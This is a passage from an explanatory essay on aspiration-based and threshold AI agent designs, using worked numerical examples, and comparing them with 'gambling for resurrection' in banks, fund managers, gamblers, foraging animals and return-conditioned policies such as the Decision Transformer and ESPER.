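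It also resolves the difficulty in Haviv's example of a limit on time spent in bad states, because an agent that remembers the adjusted limit has no reason to abandon its policy. Dima and colleagues likewise treat the current target as part of the agent's memory.

### Buying apples

The project illustrates the method with a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, which always works, or take the bus, which arrives in time with probability 2/3. If the bus is late, the robot comes home with nothing. At the market it buys either three apples or six, and its target is an average of 2.5.

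| Action at home | Lowest average | Highest average | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bus can deliver exactly 2.5 on average, so suppose the robot takes it. Its target lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market, where the range runs from 3 to 6, a quarter of the way is 3.75. After a missed bus the only possible total is 0, so the target drops to 0. The two targets average to the original one:

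2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5.

The robot averages 3.75 apples at the market by buying six a quarter of the time and three otherwise. It needs some randomness because deterministic plans yield 0, 2, 3, 4 or 6 apples on average.

A hypothetical robot with a fixed floor of 2.5 can also accept the bus, because buying six apples at the market would make the trip worth 4. Once it is at the market, three apples are enough to pass the check. If the robot breaks ties by spending as little as possible, it buys three, and the trip yields 2/3 × 3 = 2 apples on average, which is below the floor. The averaging formula for the amount an agent needs after good news gives 3.75 here, the same as the carried-over target.

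A carried-over minimum would also help in Space Traders, a delivery task whose round trip must succeed at least 88% of the time. If the agent goes out by the direct route, it arrives 90% of the time, so the return leg needs a success rate of at least 0.88/0.90, or 97.8%. The direct route home succeeds only 90% of the time, so the agent could no longer rely on it just because 90% is more than 88%.

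### An exact average or a minimum

The robot's goal is to average exactly 2.5 apples, so averaging 4 would be as much of a failure as averaging 1. An exact goal makes sense when people want a certain amount of something. SatisfIA gives the example of keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing economic output. It rejects satisficing because a satisficer still treats more of its objective as better, and pushing up an imperfect measure can defeat the measure's purpose.

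An exact target is a poor fit for the points in the coin example, where more really is better. Suppose the agent can choose between keeping 100 and taking D after heads, and between keeping 40 and taking C after tails. With an exact target of 50, aspiration propagation gives these constructed figures:

| Situation | Lowest average | Highest average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 45 | 80 | 50 |
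| After heads | 50 | 100 | 57.1 |
| After tails | 40 | 60 | 42.9 |

The target lies one seventh of the way up each range. After heads, the agent keeps its 100 points with probability 1/7 and takes D otherwise. After tails, it takes C with probability 1/7. It ends with nothing about 28% of the time, compared with about 75% for a re-checking agent that always takes D and C. But if it refused every exchange, it would never end with nothing and would average 70 points. The agent now gives up gains deliberately, because its target is exactly 50 and an average of 70 is too high.

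Dima and colleagues also allow the target to be a range. An agent that wants at least 50 before the toss would start with a range from 50 to 80, where 80 is the most it can expect. Their algorithm updates this range by moving its midpoint as in step 4 and keeping its width, shrinking the range if it no longer fits. After heads, the range becomes 63.6 to 93.6. The lower end protects much of the gain, but the upper end is below 100, so the agent has to take D at least 13% of the time.

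They point out this effect themselves and see an advantage in it, because an agent that begins as a satisficer comes to avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. For a designer who values points, it is the same kind of waste on a smaller scale. They also mention that, in tasks with a single quantity, the agent could instead rescale each end of the range separately. The range after heads then runs from 57.1 to 100, and the agent may keep everything.

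Even this version sets a minimum target of 42.9 after tails, so the agent must take C at least one time in seven. This gambling is avoidable, since minimum targets of 60 after heads and 40 after tails also average 50 and require no long shot. The proportional rule in step 4 is one of many ways to divide a target between branches, and it raises the target after bad news whenever a long shot raises the highest achievable value. Still, it limits how often the agent gambles. If C were worth 600 instead of 60, the agent would have to take it only about one time in 60, whereas a re-checking agent without another passing option would take it every time.

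### Checking only once

A simpler fix is for the agent to stop checking once a plan meets the threshold and then carry out that plan, as an agent that chooses whole plans does.

One difficulty is that the number of plans grows exponentially. With ten coin tosses in a row and two options after every possible sequence of results, the agent has 2,046 decision points and therefore 2²⁰⁴⁶ complete plans. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* gives this growth as a reason to prefer methods that decide one step at a time. Dima and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to list the plans, and the time it takes to prepare for a task is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states.

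An agent that has stopped checking also ignores news its plan did not foresee. Suppose that after tails someone unexpectedly offers a sure 55 for the 40 points. A re-checking agent would accept, but an agent that has stopped checking would carry on with its plan. It would also carry on if it discovered that the plan had passed the original check only because it had overestimated a long shot. A designer could let the agent check again after a surprise, but would then need to specify which target applies.

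### Never failing a later check

A designer might instead use a stricter check, requiring that the agent's expected value never fall below t, whatever it learns. This rule would lead the agent to blind itself or switch itself off to avoid bad news.

Not looking can forfeit expected points. Suppose an agent that sees tails can exchange its 40 points for a sure 48. Looking would raise the value of the plan from 70 to (100 + 48)/2 = 74. The rule forbids looking, even though the exchange is a safe improvement, because 48 is still below 50. If the long shot C were available instead, the agent could look, because it would have an option worth 60 after tails.

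Forcing the agent to look does not fix the rule. The agent would then have to reject the original coin lottery, even though its average is 70, unless it had an option worth at least 50 after tails. The threshold would become a minimum for every possible piece of news instead of a requirement on the average before the toss.

### A ceiling as well as a floor

Armstrong's 2017 proposal adds an upper limit to keep expected utility within a range. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* calls such an agent a doubly bounded satisficer, with lower limit q and upper limit r. The agent generally won't turn itself into a maximiser, which might exceed r, or a minimiser, which might fall below q.

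Without uncertainty, the agent can pick a policy whose utility lies between the limits. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of a new utility function that is 1 when the original utility is within the limits and 0 otherwise, so the design does not entirely rule out maximising.

Under uncertainty, even a modest-looking target range can require the agent to maximise. In the post's example, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and choose one as its utility. Choosing at random gives an average of 1/2, which satisfies a narrow range around 1/2. But if the range is around 2/3, the agent must choose the larger number almost every time, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

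Both policies keep the average within the band before the numbers appear. If an agent applied the band around 1/2 again after seeing 0.8 and 0.9, neither number would pass, but both would pass if the agent used only a floor.

The doubly bounded satisficer may also prefer to avoid information. If it can modify itself before the information arrives, the information cannot hurt, because the agent can make itself ignore it. If it cannot modify itself, whether it wants the information depends partly on how it breaks ties. The post adds that the problem is clearer when the set of acceptable values has a gap. Suppose an agent accepts an expected value from 0 to 20 or from 80 to 100. A plan that yields 10 if a fair coin lands tails and 90 if it lands heads is acceptable after either result, but its expected value before the flip is 50, which falls in the gap.

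This case also limits the earlier result that an agent that passes in every branch cannot miss its threshold. The result extends to an unbroken range but fails for a range with a gap. Dima and colleagues require their sets of acceptable values to be convex, which for a single quantity means unbroken.

### When the model is wrong

Aspiration propagation avoids these problems with information and ceilings, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of the agent's model. Suppose the bus reaches the market a third of the time, but the robot believes it does so two thirds of the time. The robot still sets its target at 3.75 apples when it reaches the market, so it averages 1/3 × 3.75 = 1.25 apples, half its goal, and it can't detect the mistake from anything that happens during the trip.

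The project's working hypothesis is that the agent has a good enough model. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* concedes that a real agent will never have a perfect model, but argues that designers should first solve the problems that arise even without learning. This is a sensible order for research, but the guarantee does not yet cover the model errors that make long shots most dangerous.

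In the coin example, the carried-over target reduces the damage from such errors. Suppose C is really worth 30 instead of 60. A re-checking agent that takes both D and C averages 40. An agent with an exact carried-over target of 50 takes C only one time in seven after tails and averages about 47.9, so it misses its target by about 2 points instead of 10.

Correcting for past results can also help when the agent repeats a task. In the weekly version of the apple example, the household wants 5 apples in reserve besides the 21 it eats, so it tells the robot to buy 21 + (5 − x) apples on average, where x is the current stock. Suppose a faulty model makes the robot buy 10% fewer than it intends. The stock then settles at about 2.7 apples, where 0.9 × (26 − x) = 21, so the household still gets 21 apples a week but has a smaller reserve.

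The household subtracts what it already has, which is return-to-go reasoning applied between trips. It does this to correct errors over time, not to decide how much the robot should require in each branch of a single trip.

### Accepting poor results after bad luck

After a missed bus, the robot's target is 0, so it meets the target even if it comes home with nothing. This prevents a desperate search for apples, but the household may not be satisfied with the result. A delivery robot carrying medicine should probably keep trying after its first route fails, even if other trips would have brought the average up to the target.

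Adding the extra attempts to the model would raise both the highest achievable value after a missed bus and the target. But the robot would still try only as hard as it needed to meet its share of the average. If the designer needs a minimum result on every trip, an average over trips is the wrong goal to carry forward.

The opposite complaint applies after good luck. At the market, the robot aims for 3.75 apples to make up for trips on which it missed the bus. If the household eats the apples the same day, a surplus can't make up for an earlier hungry day, so Haviv's objection to letting decisions depend on events that can no longer happen is strong. The objection is much weaker for the weekly household, because a surplus this week covers a later shortfall.

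### The same average with different spreads

A carried-over target fixes the average but not the spread. Instead of taking the bus, the robot could choose randomly between walking, which has a target of 3, and staying at home, which has a target of 0. If it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples, the average is again 2.5.

| Plan | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Standard deviation |
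|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.1 |
| Walk or stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 1.1 |

How the agent sets action targets also affects the spread. In another of the project's examples, an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. Under step 2, both actions keep a target of 1 on the first day, so the agent buys exactly one apple over the two days. If it instead rescaled the target to each action's range, the action targets would be 0.5 and 1.5. It would then toss a coin each day and buy the wrong number half the time.

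Step 2 also has a drawback. If the agent takes an action whose range does not contain the current target, the new target sits at one end of that range, and from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser. In the apple example, the agent only buys three apples, but in a task with dangerous extremes this behaviour could defeat the purpose of the design.

Dima and colleagues suggest keeping the spread down by favouring actions whose targets are close to the current one. In the apple example, this wrongly favours the bus, which has a target of exactly 2.5, over walking and staying at home, which have targets of 3 and 0. The bus trip is risky, so it gives almost twice the standard deviation of a mix of the other two. Their more thorough method calculates the variance of the final total, including later choices, and would favour the mix.

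The general algorithm can also carry over limits on the probability of particular outcomes. The probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so the agent can track that quantity alongside the number of apples. A designer could ask for 2.5 apples on average and at most a 20% chance of none, which would rule out always taking the bus but allow the other plan. The limit applies to the average over branches, so the agent may still accept a higher risk in one branch if it faces a lower risk in another.

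### Added safety criteria

Usually many plans meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues want the agent to use this freedom to act safely. They propose scoring each action on several safety criteria, taking a weighted sum of the scores, and choosing at random with a preference for low totals. The probability of choosing an action with total g is proportional to e^(−βg), so a larger β makes the preference stronger. With β = 2, an action with a total of 0 is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with a total of 1.

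One criterion compares the agent's behaviour with a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks, and penalises departures from it. Another, called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if something inside it failed. The disordering potential is about 10 bits for a state from which the agent could bring about any of 1,000 equally likely sequences of events, and 0 for a state with only one possible continuation.

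The second criterion would discourage an agent from putting itself in a position to cause chaos. It might not discourage irreversible losses, because an agent that has destroyed its only factory may also have few possible futures left. A designer worried about such losses would need a separate criterion.

The project's early experiments show how easily simpler criteria can misfire. In one toy task, an agent must bring home fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat at most six a day. One criterion penalised targets near the ends of the achievable range, which was meant to keep the agent's actions moderate. The agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then rested. Another criterion penalised large harvests directly. The agent did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and then had to harvest six on each of the last two. When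 the two criteria were added together, the agent still harvested six apples on the first day.

The team attributed the problem to using criteria based only on the next step, and turned to measures such as disordering potential that take later actions into account. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) describes the research as exploratory and reports no clear conclusions.

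## Banks, fund managers, gamblers and foraging animals near a target

Firms, people and animals sometimes take more risk when they fall short of what they need. But few of them compare an expected value with a threshold, so when they behave like the re-checking agent, the cause may be different. The term "gambling for resurrection" comes from the best-documented case, that of failing banks.

### The American thrift crisis

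During the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, came to owe more than their assets were worth, and many stayed open. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, explain why the owners of an insolvent thrift had strong reasons to make risky investments. If an investment failed, the owners had little or nothing more to lose, and the federal deposit insurer, backed by taxpayers, would eventually cover the extra loss. If it succeeded, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the gain. They call this "gambling for resurrection".

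They presented their paper in May 1990 and treated the phrase as already in use. Similar images had been around for a few years. Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, described insolvent institutions that stayed open as "zombie" institutions. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, wrote of "endgame gambles". Brumbaugh, Carron and Litan (1989), in *Cleaning Up the Depository Institutions Mess*, said that insolvent thrifts had an incentive to "bet the bank" every day, since an extraordinary gain could bring a dead institution back to life. The idea is older than these phrases, and Cass Business School traces academic discussion of the problem back to at least the 1970s.

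At the end of 1986, 468 insolvent thrifts with $126 billion in assets were still operating because their insurer could not afford to close them. Brumbaugh and colleagues estimate that closing them or merging them with healthier firms would have cost $22 billion at that year's prices. By early 1989 they put the total cost at between $87 billion and $136 billion, including thrifts that were weak but not yet officially insolvent.

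Romer and Weingast hold Congress largely responsible because it gave the insurer too little money to close many thrifts and intervened when regulators tried to enforce the rules. Kane adds that officials gambled too, since a regulator who hopes to move to a better job gains by keeping bad news quiet until then, even if the losses grow.

Rising costs do not prove that the thrifts were gambling. An insolvent thrift owes more than its assets are worth and pays interest on the whole debt, so its shortfall can grow even if it takes no risks. Property markets in oil-producing regions also collapsed in the middle of the decade, and some owners stole from their thrifts.

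Kane's account of two state insurance funds that failed in 1985 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Home State Savings Bank in Ohio lost $145 million through what he describes as apparently corrupt dealings with a securities firm. State examiners had found the problem in 1980, when the losses were still small, but successive officials let the bank carry on. In Maryland, fraud destroyed the net worth of several large thrifts. Officials still let these thrifts grow by offering high interest rates on deposits and putting the money into speculative property loans. The loans look like gambling for resurrection, but the earlier fraud does not.

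### How limited liability rewards a bad gamble

Limited liability means a firm's owners can lose what they have invested but do not have to pay its remaining debts. In a constructed example, a bank has assets worth 90 and debts of 100. If it closes today, the creditors get 90 and the owners get nothing. The owners can instead exchange all the assets for a gamble that has a 20% chance of returning 150 and an 80% chance of returning 50.

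| | Total value | Owners receive | Creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close today | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Gamble succeeds (20%) | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Gamble fails (80%) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Average if the bank gambles | 70 | 10 | 60 |

The gamble loses 20 on average, but the owners still gain 10 because the creditors lose 30. If the government insures the deposits, it bears that loss instead.

If the assets turn out to be worth V, the creditors receive min(V, 100) and the owners receive max(V − 100, 0). The creditors' share is the same as utility capped at 100, and the owners receive any value above that cap. The cap explains why the gamble looks so poor to the creditors.

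The gamble tempts the owners only when they have little left to lose. With assets of 120, they would have a stake of 20, and the same gamble would reduce it to 10. They would refuse the gamble whenever the assets were worth more than 110. The Los Angeles Times' *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed* argues that deposit insurance offers owners a one-way gamble only when their institution has very little or no net worth. It uses this to explain why the problem became serious only years after researchers had noticed it.

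Unlike threshold agents, these owners maximise the expected value of a payoff that cannot fall below zero. The safe option remains available to them, but they value it at zero because every further loss falls on someone else. A threshold agent counts losses in full and rules out options that fail its check. If it counted the bank's total value and required 100, it would reject the gamble, which is worth only 70.

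The two differ more clearly on a fair bet. If the chance of 150 were 40%, the gamble would be worth 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = 90, the same as the assets. The owners would gain 20 on average from the wider spread alone, but the threshold agent would still refuse because 90 is below 100.

The two mechanisms can also work together. For example, a manager may have to deliver an expected payoff of at least 5 to the owners. Closing the bank delivers 0 and fails this check, while the original gamble delivers 10 and passes. The check therefore forces the manager to gamble, and the floor keeps the harm out of the owners' expected payoff.

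### Promises that owners do not want to keep

Owners can also benefit from committing in advance not to gamble with their creditors' money. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) reviews the reasoning. Lenders charge a firm more if they expect it to take advantage of them, but once the firm has borrowed, its owners no longer want to keep a promise not to do so. Firms partly solve this problem by accepting restrictions in their loan contracts and by building a reputation as good borrowers.

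The owners are in a similar position to Sally the Satisficer, who would like to bind her later self before the coin toss. Her later choice lowers an average that she cared about from the start, whereas the owners' later choice raises their own payoff and hurts them beforehand only because lenders anticipate it and charge more. Insured depositors have little reason to charge more for the risk, so deposit insurance removes much of this pressure on the owners.

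Kane (1987) suggests making the owners of insured institutions liable for more than they have invested, up to some multiple of the face value of their shares. If the constructed bank closed today under this rule, its owners would have to cover the shortfall of 10. If they gambled, they would have a 20% chance of gaining 50 and would otherwise pay their full limit, L, for an average of 10 − 0.8 × L. They would prefer to close if this average were worse than −10, which happens when L is above 25.

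The remedy works by changing which losses the owners count. A threshold agent that already counted every loss would not respond to it, because the agent refuses a safe 90 for falling short of the 100 its check requires.

### Long shots, safer-looking bets and looting

Even owners with nothing to lose may not want a bet with a small chance of a large gain. The Macroresilience blog post *Negatively Skewed Bets and Fraud* (2009) argues that maximising volatility makes sense only for owners who hold many other investments. It argues that owners with a large part of their wealth in the thrift should maximise the probability of a good outcome, using bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose a great deal.

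For example, the constructed bank might exchange its assets for an 80% chance of 101 and a 20% chance of 46, which is also worth 90. The owners would receive only 0.8 on average, compared with 10 from the long shot, but the bank would survive four times in five instead of once in five. An owner who chose this bet would be following something close to a probability target, and outsiders might think the bank was sound until it took the loss.

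Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* (1993) gives a different explanation of the crisis, in which owners profit by taking money out of a firm and letting it go bankrupt. According to Leonhardt, in *The Looting of America*, they argued that anyone trying to make an honest profit would have behaved quite differently. The investors often failed to check standard information about borrowers, and sometimes did not ask for it.

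A thrift owner who is gambling needs a loan to have some chance of paying off, while one who is looting only needs to take the money out before the loan goes bad. Both leave a bankrupt thrift with terrible loans on its books, so we can't tell them apart by the size of the losses. Careless lending is better evidence of looting, because a gambler has a reason to check how likely the borrower is to repay.

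### What distressed banks did

*Troubled savings and loan institutions*, a study of the 300 largest thrifts, fits the gambling story fairly well. It reports that only 13% of them recovered between the end of 1979 and the end of 1989. When the crisis began, the thrifts that later recovered were operating much like those that later failed. By the mid-1980s, they were minimising risk while the others were taking risks.

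The comparison suggests that the largest thrifts seldom recovered by gambling. It does not establish that risk-taking caused the failures, because the thrifts in the worst condition had both the strongest reason to gamble and the poorest prospects if they did not.

Ben-David and colleagues ran a broader test on American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods with different regulations that each included a financial crisis. They counted a bank as distressed in a given quarter if it was in the bottom tenth of the sample on both equity as a share of assets and Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with how much its earnings fluctuate. About 4.1% of the quarterly observations in the first period and 3.1% in the second met both conditions.

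The banks that met the definition were in real danger. They were about 18% more likely to fail within three years in the first period and 19% more likely in the second, against average failure rates of 2.0% and 1.7%.

On average, these banks borrowed less and took less risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the incentive to gamble dominated. Their ratio of equity to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points over the following year outside crises, and by less during crises. They cut dividends, raised new equity, closed branches and reduced staff. They also lowered the interest they paid on deposits, whereas the Maryland thrifts had raised money for speculation by offering high rates. The banks' earnings became less volatile and their share of bad loans fell.

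Some of the improvement in these ratios might have happened anyway. Banks selected for unusually bad figures often have better ones a year later because part of what made the figures bad was temporary. Temporary causes cannot easily explain the closed branches and reduced dividends, since the banks decided to make those changes.

Survivorship is another possible problem, since a bank that gambles and fails within the year drops out of the comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the test over a single quarter and found very similar results. They also found that banks in the quarters before failure were shrinking too and had cut their dividends to zero. These banks' debts grew relative to their assets because they were making large losses and most raised no new equity.

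Ben-David and colleagues' finding that distressed banks reduce leverage and risk contradicts a common view among banking economists. In their slides for *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), an earlier version of the work, they quote a 2004 paper in which Freixas, Rochet and Parigi call such gambling typical of banks in distress. The abstract of the December 2025 revision still reports the finding.

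The researchers do not rule out that a minority of banks gamble, even if banks reduce risk on average. Banks might also have reduced risk even further without the incentive to gamble. The data may miss some risks, although the researchers think it unlikely that banks generally reduced visible risks while adding hidden ones.

One reason for the difference from the thrift crisis may be that a solvent bank can repair its finances without gambling. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 96, so its equity is 4% of its assets. If it sells 40 of its assets at full value and uses the money to repay debt, it has assets of 60 and debts of 56, and its equity rises to 6.7%. A bank with assets of 90 and debts of 100 would still owe 10 more than it has after the same sale, so it needs new capital or a lucky investment to become solvent.

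Most of the distressed banks in the study did not fail, so many of them probably still had a safe way to improve. The zombie thrifts were closer to the agent after tails, which has no safe option that passes the threshold. Ben-David and colleagues also list regulation, the value of a bank's licence to its owners and managers' personal incentives among the forces that may outweigh the temptation to gamble.

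Loans from weak European banks to failing firms are another disputed case. After the European Central Bank announced in 2012 that it was prepared to buy government bonds, banks whose finances had improved enough began to lend more. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, banks that remained weak were especially likely to lend to existing customers, including some that might well default. These banks may have been gambling on the customers' recovery, or they may just have been postponing the losses they would have had to record if the customers had defaulted.

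### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual funds pool investors' money to buy shares, and their managers compete on yearly performance. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money flows disproportionately to the top-ranked funds. Investors do not withdraw money from poor performers to the same extent, so a manager can gain more from a high rank than they lose from a low one.

Managers' own pay often has the same shape. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article in the business magazine strategy+business, finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical scheme. A manager in the top quarter of comparable funds earns a bonus equal to their salary, a manager in the next quarter earns a bonus of half their salary, and anyone below the median earns no bonus. A manager slightly below the median in December therefore has little to lose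 by taking more risk.

In a constructed example, one manager expects to finish 5 percentage points below the median and another expects to finish 5 points above it. If their results relative to the median follow a bell curve, each manager's chance of finishing above it depends on how widely their portfolio's results could vary.

| Standard deviation | Manager behind | Manager ahead |
|---|---|---|
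| 4 points | 11% | 89% |
| 10 points | 31% | 69% |

The riskier portfolio gives the manager who is behind a better chance of catching up, even if its expected return is somewhat lower. If switching to it lowered her expected return by 1 point, her chance would still be 27%. Accepting a lower expected return for a wider spread is risk-seeking in the strict sense. The manager who is ahead should cut risk to protect his lead.

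Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this prediction on 334 growth-oriented funds. The data run from 1976 to 1991 according to their abstract, but the analysis covers 1980 to 1991 according to the magazine article. They treated each year as a separate contest and divided the funds into winners and losers by their returns up to mid-year. They then compared each fund's return volatility in the second half of the year with that in the first. Mid-year losers tended to increase volatility more than mid-year winners. The effect was much stronger towards the end of the sample, when the press paid more attention to fund rankings.

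The test measures a difference between the groups, so the result can be positive even if winners did not become more cautious. Both groups can take more risk later in the year, as long as the losers increase theirs more.

Later tests have had mixed results. In one sample, losers raised risk more from 1990 to 1996, but from 1997 to 2003 winners increased risk and kept their lead. In theory, too, the leading manager may rationally choose the more volatile portfolio when managers respond to one another's choices and cannot bet on falling prices.

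The original pattern also has a simpler explanation. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, point out that share prices tend to fluctuate more after low returns, so a fund that did badly in the first half of the year may become more volatile even if its manager does nothing. To check, they calculated how volatile each fund would have been if it had kept its mid-year holdings for the rest of the year. The difference between this figure and the fund's actual volatility indicates how much the manager's trading contributed. The pattern between losers and winners looked much the same with the holdings fixed, and the managers' trading contributed little.

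Even if managers did respond as Brown and colleagues proposed, they would resemble agents with a probability target. A threshold on the expected result would not favour the risky portfolio over the safe one, since both leave the trailing manager 5 points short on average. The manager who is ahead also has a reason to protect the lead, whereas post-success indifference would make him as willing to risk it as to keep it.

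### Managers above and below a bonus limit

Many company bonus plans pay nothing until profit reaches a lower limit, and some pay nothing extra above an upper one. In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1985), Paul Healy found that managers under such plans tended to use their discretion over the accounts to reduce reported profit when it was outside the two limits, and to increase it when it was between them.

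Suppose a manager earns no bonus on a profit below 50, and the bonus rises with profit from 50 to 100 and then stops rising. A manager with a profit of 120 can shift 20 into next year without losing any bonus this year. A manager with a profit of 30, who could raise it to only 35, cannot earn a bonus this year and may as well shift what profit they can into next year.

The manager below the limit reacts to bad news by giving up on this year's target rather than taking a risky gamble. Above the limit, extra profit is worth nothing to the manager this year, as under capped utility, but the manager does not waste it because it can count toward next year's bonus. Both reactions depend on being able to move profit between years, which the agent in the coin example cannot do.

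Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan re-examined this finding in 1995 and again found that managers held profit down at the upper limit. They found no evidence that managers did this below the lower limit, and argued that Healy's method had probably produced his earlier result there. Bad years also bring genuine write-downs, which reduce reported profit whether or not a manager is thinking about a bonus.

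### People after losses and wins

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson studied how earlier results affect later bets. After a gain, people became more willing to gamble, as if betting the casino's money instead of their own (the house-money effect). After a loss, they generally became more cautious, but they were attracted to gambles that offered a chance to break even (the break-even effect).

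For instance, someone who has just lost £20 may prefer a 25% chance of winning £20 to a sure £5, even though both are worth the same on average, because winning the £20 would recover the loss. The break-even effect gives them no reason to take an even-money bet of £5, which is too small to recover it.

The break-even effect is the closer match to gambling for resurrection. It again suggests that the person has a target for the actual outcome, not for the average outcome. If the person required an expected final result of zero, neither the sure £5 nor the 25% chance would be enough, because each leaves an average loss of £15. The gamble is attractive because one of its outcomes erases the loss.

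People showing the house-money effect risk their gains, as a threshold agent may do after good news. But someone who accepts a fair bet with their winnings might still refuse one that loses heavily on average. A test of post-success indifference would have to offer bets that lose money on average but still pass the agent's check. For example, suppose someone who has won £20 can stake all of it on an even chance of getting £10 back. The bet loses £15 on average, but it leaves an expected gain of £5, so it would pass a check that required only an average of at least zero.

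Alex Imas later found, in *The Realization Effect* (2016), that people took more risk after a loss they had not yet paid and less after one they had paid. Studies that record losses in different ways can therefore get opposite results. Casino records are also hard to interpret, because people who keep playing after a loss may differ from those who go home.

### Foragers short of food

A small bird that has not eaten enough by dusk may starve during the night. A feeding site with variable rewards may give it the best chance of survival if its expected intake is below what it needs, but a steady site is safer if its expected intake is more than enough. Behavioural ecologists call this the energy-budget rule. It is a probability target in which t is the food the animal needs, and it uses the same bell-curve calculation as the choice between the two fund portfolios.

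In an early demonstration of the rule, Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported in 1980 that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, tended to prefer variable rewards when they were short of energy and steady rewards when they were not. Later experiments did not reliably find the same switch. Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the field in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (2013) and described the rule's record as mixed, though it had inspired a lot of research.

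Animals may have preferences about variability that have little to do with starvation. In many experiments they avoid variable amounts of food but favour variable delays before receiving it, whatever their energy reserves. The way they perceive and remember amounts and times could produce both preferences. Laboratory animals may also be less hungry than the theory requires, since researchers rarely let them get close to starving.

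Where the rule holds, an animal with plenty of food becomes more careful, which is the opposite of post-success indifference. Researchers usually offer the animal two sites with the same average reward but different spreads, so these experiments cannot detect a threshold on expected value.

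## AI systems given a number to reach

Some AI systems take a numerical target as an input, so researchers can change the number and see how the behaviour changes. The clearest case is a return-conditioned policy, which learns from recordings of earlier attempts at a task. The return of an attempt is the total reward collected. During training, a model learns to predict each recorded action from the situation and the return that followed. An operator then enters the return they want, and the system takes the action the model predicts.

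The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. As Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explain in *You Can't Count on Luck*, such a system takes the desired outcome as given and predicts which action usually came next in its data. It doesn't estimate how good each action is. Its target is a return-to-go, the reward still to be collected, which falls as the system collects rewards.

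### Copying lucky gambles

Paster and colleagues use a gambling task with a single decision to show what can go wrong. The system has three actions, and each makes up a third of the recorded data. One always returns 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one of them, with an average return of −2.5, also sometimes returns 1.

Suppose the operator asks for a return of 1. Of the recorded attempts that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A model that learns these proportions perfectly will gamble a third of the time, and its average return will be

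2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

By Bayes' rule, an action's share of the attempts with return R is proportional to how often it appears in the data times its chance of producing R. The safe action always returns 1. The gamble supplies half as many of the attempts that return 1, so it must return 1 half the time and lose 6 on average the other half. Those losses don't affect what the model does when an operator asks for 1, because the model copies only the attempts that returned 1.

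More data doesn't help, because even with unlimited data, exactly a third of the attempts the model is trained to copy would still be gambles. A larger model would only reproduce that proportion more accurately.

The action shares that the return-conditioned policy copies depend on the chance of reaching a particular return, so the policy is closer to a probability target than to a threshold on expected value. But an agent that maximised its chance of getting 1 would always take the safe action, and so would a threshold agent with t = 1, because both gambles fail its check. The return-conditioned policy does worse than either because it chooses actions in proportion to their past successes instead of always choosing the best one.

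Paster and colleagues note that most of the standard tests had hidden this weakness. Those tasks involved little or no chance, so a sequence of actions that had worked once would work again.

### Asking for an average

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably reach a goal only if the fact that an attempt reached it gives no information about how chance events turned out. A return of 1 does not meet this condition, because any gamble taken in an attempt that returned 1 must have won.

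Their remedy, called ESPER, has three steps:

1. One network sorts the recorded attempts into groups, while a second tries to use the group labels to predict what the environment will do next. The first network learns to make its labels useless for this, so that they carry no information about luck. Putting everything into one group would also achieve that, so the labels must help to predict the system's own actions as well.
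2. ESPER calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains a policy on these averages in place of the returns that individual attempts happened to get.

In the gambling task, each group could contain all the attempts that took the same action. Losing gambles would then count towards their group's average, and only the safe action would average 1.

The next table gives each method's best average score, on a scale where the best possible policy scores 1. CQL is a method that learns the value of each action.

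| Task | Return-conditioned policy | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score of −0.02 had a large standard deviation, 0.24 over three training runs. The return-conditioned policy beat CQL at Connect Four, so copying some lucky attempts does not always ruin a policy.

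ESPER turns a request for an outcome into a request for an expected value. This prevents the system from treating a lucky result as the sign of a good choice, but it does not rule out long shots. Suppose a perfect version of ESPER faces the three options after tails. It can keep 40 points, take B (a 30% chance of 100, for an average of 30) or take C (a 1% chance of 6,000, for an average of 60). If the operator asks for an average of 60, it takes C and ends with nothing 99% of the time. If the operator asks for 50, no option has that average, and the choice depends on how the network handles a request unlike anything in its data.

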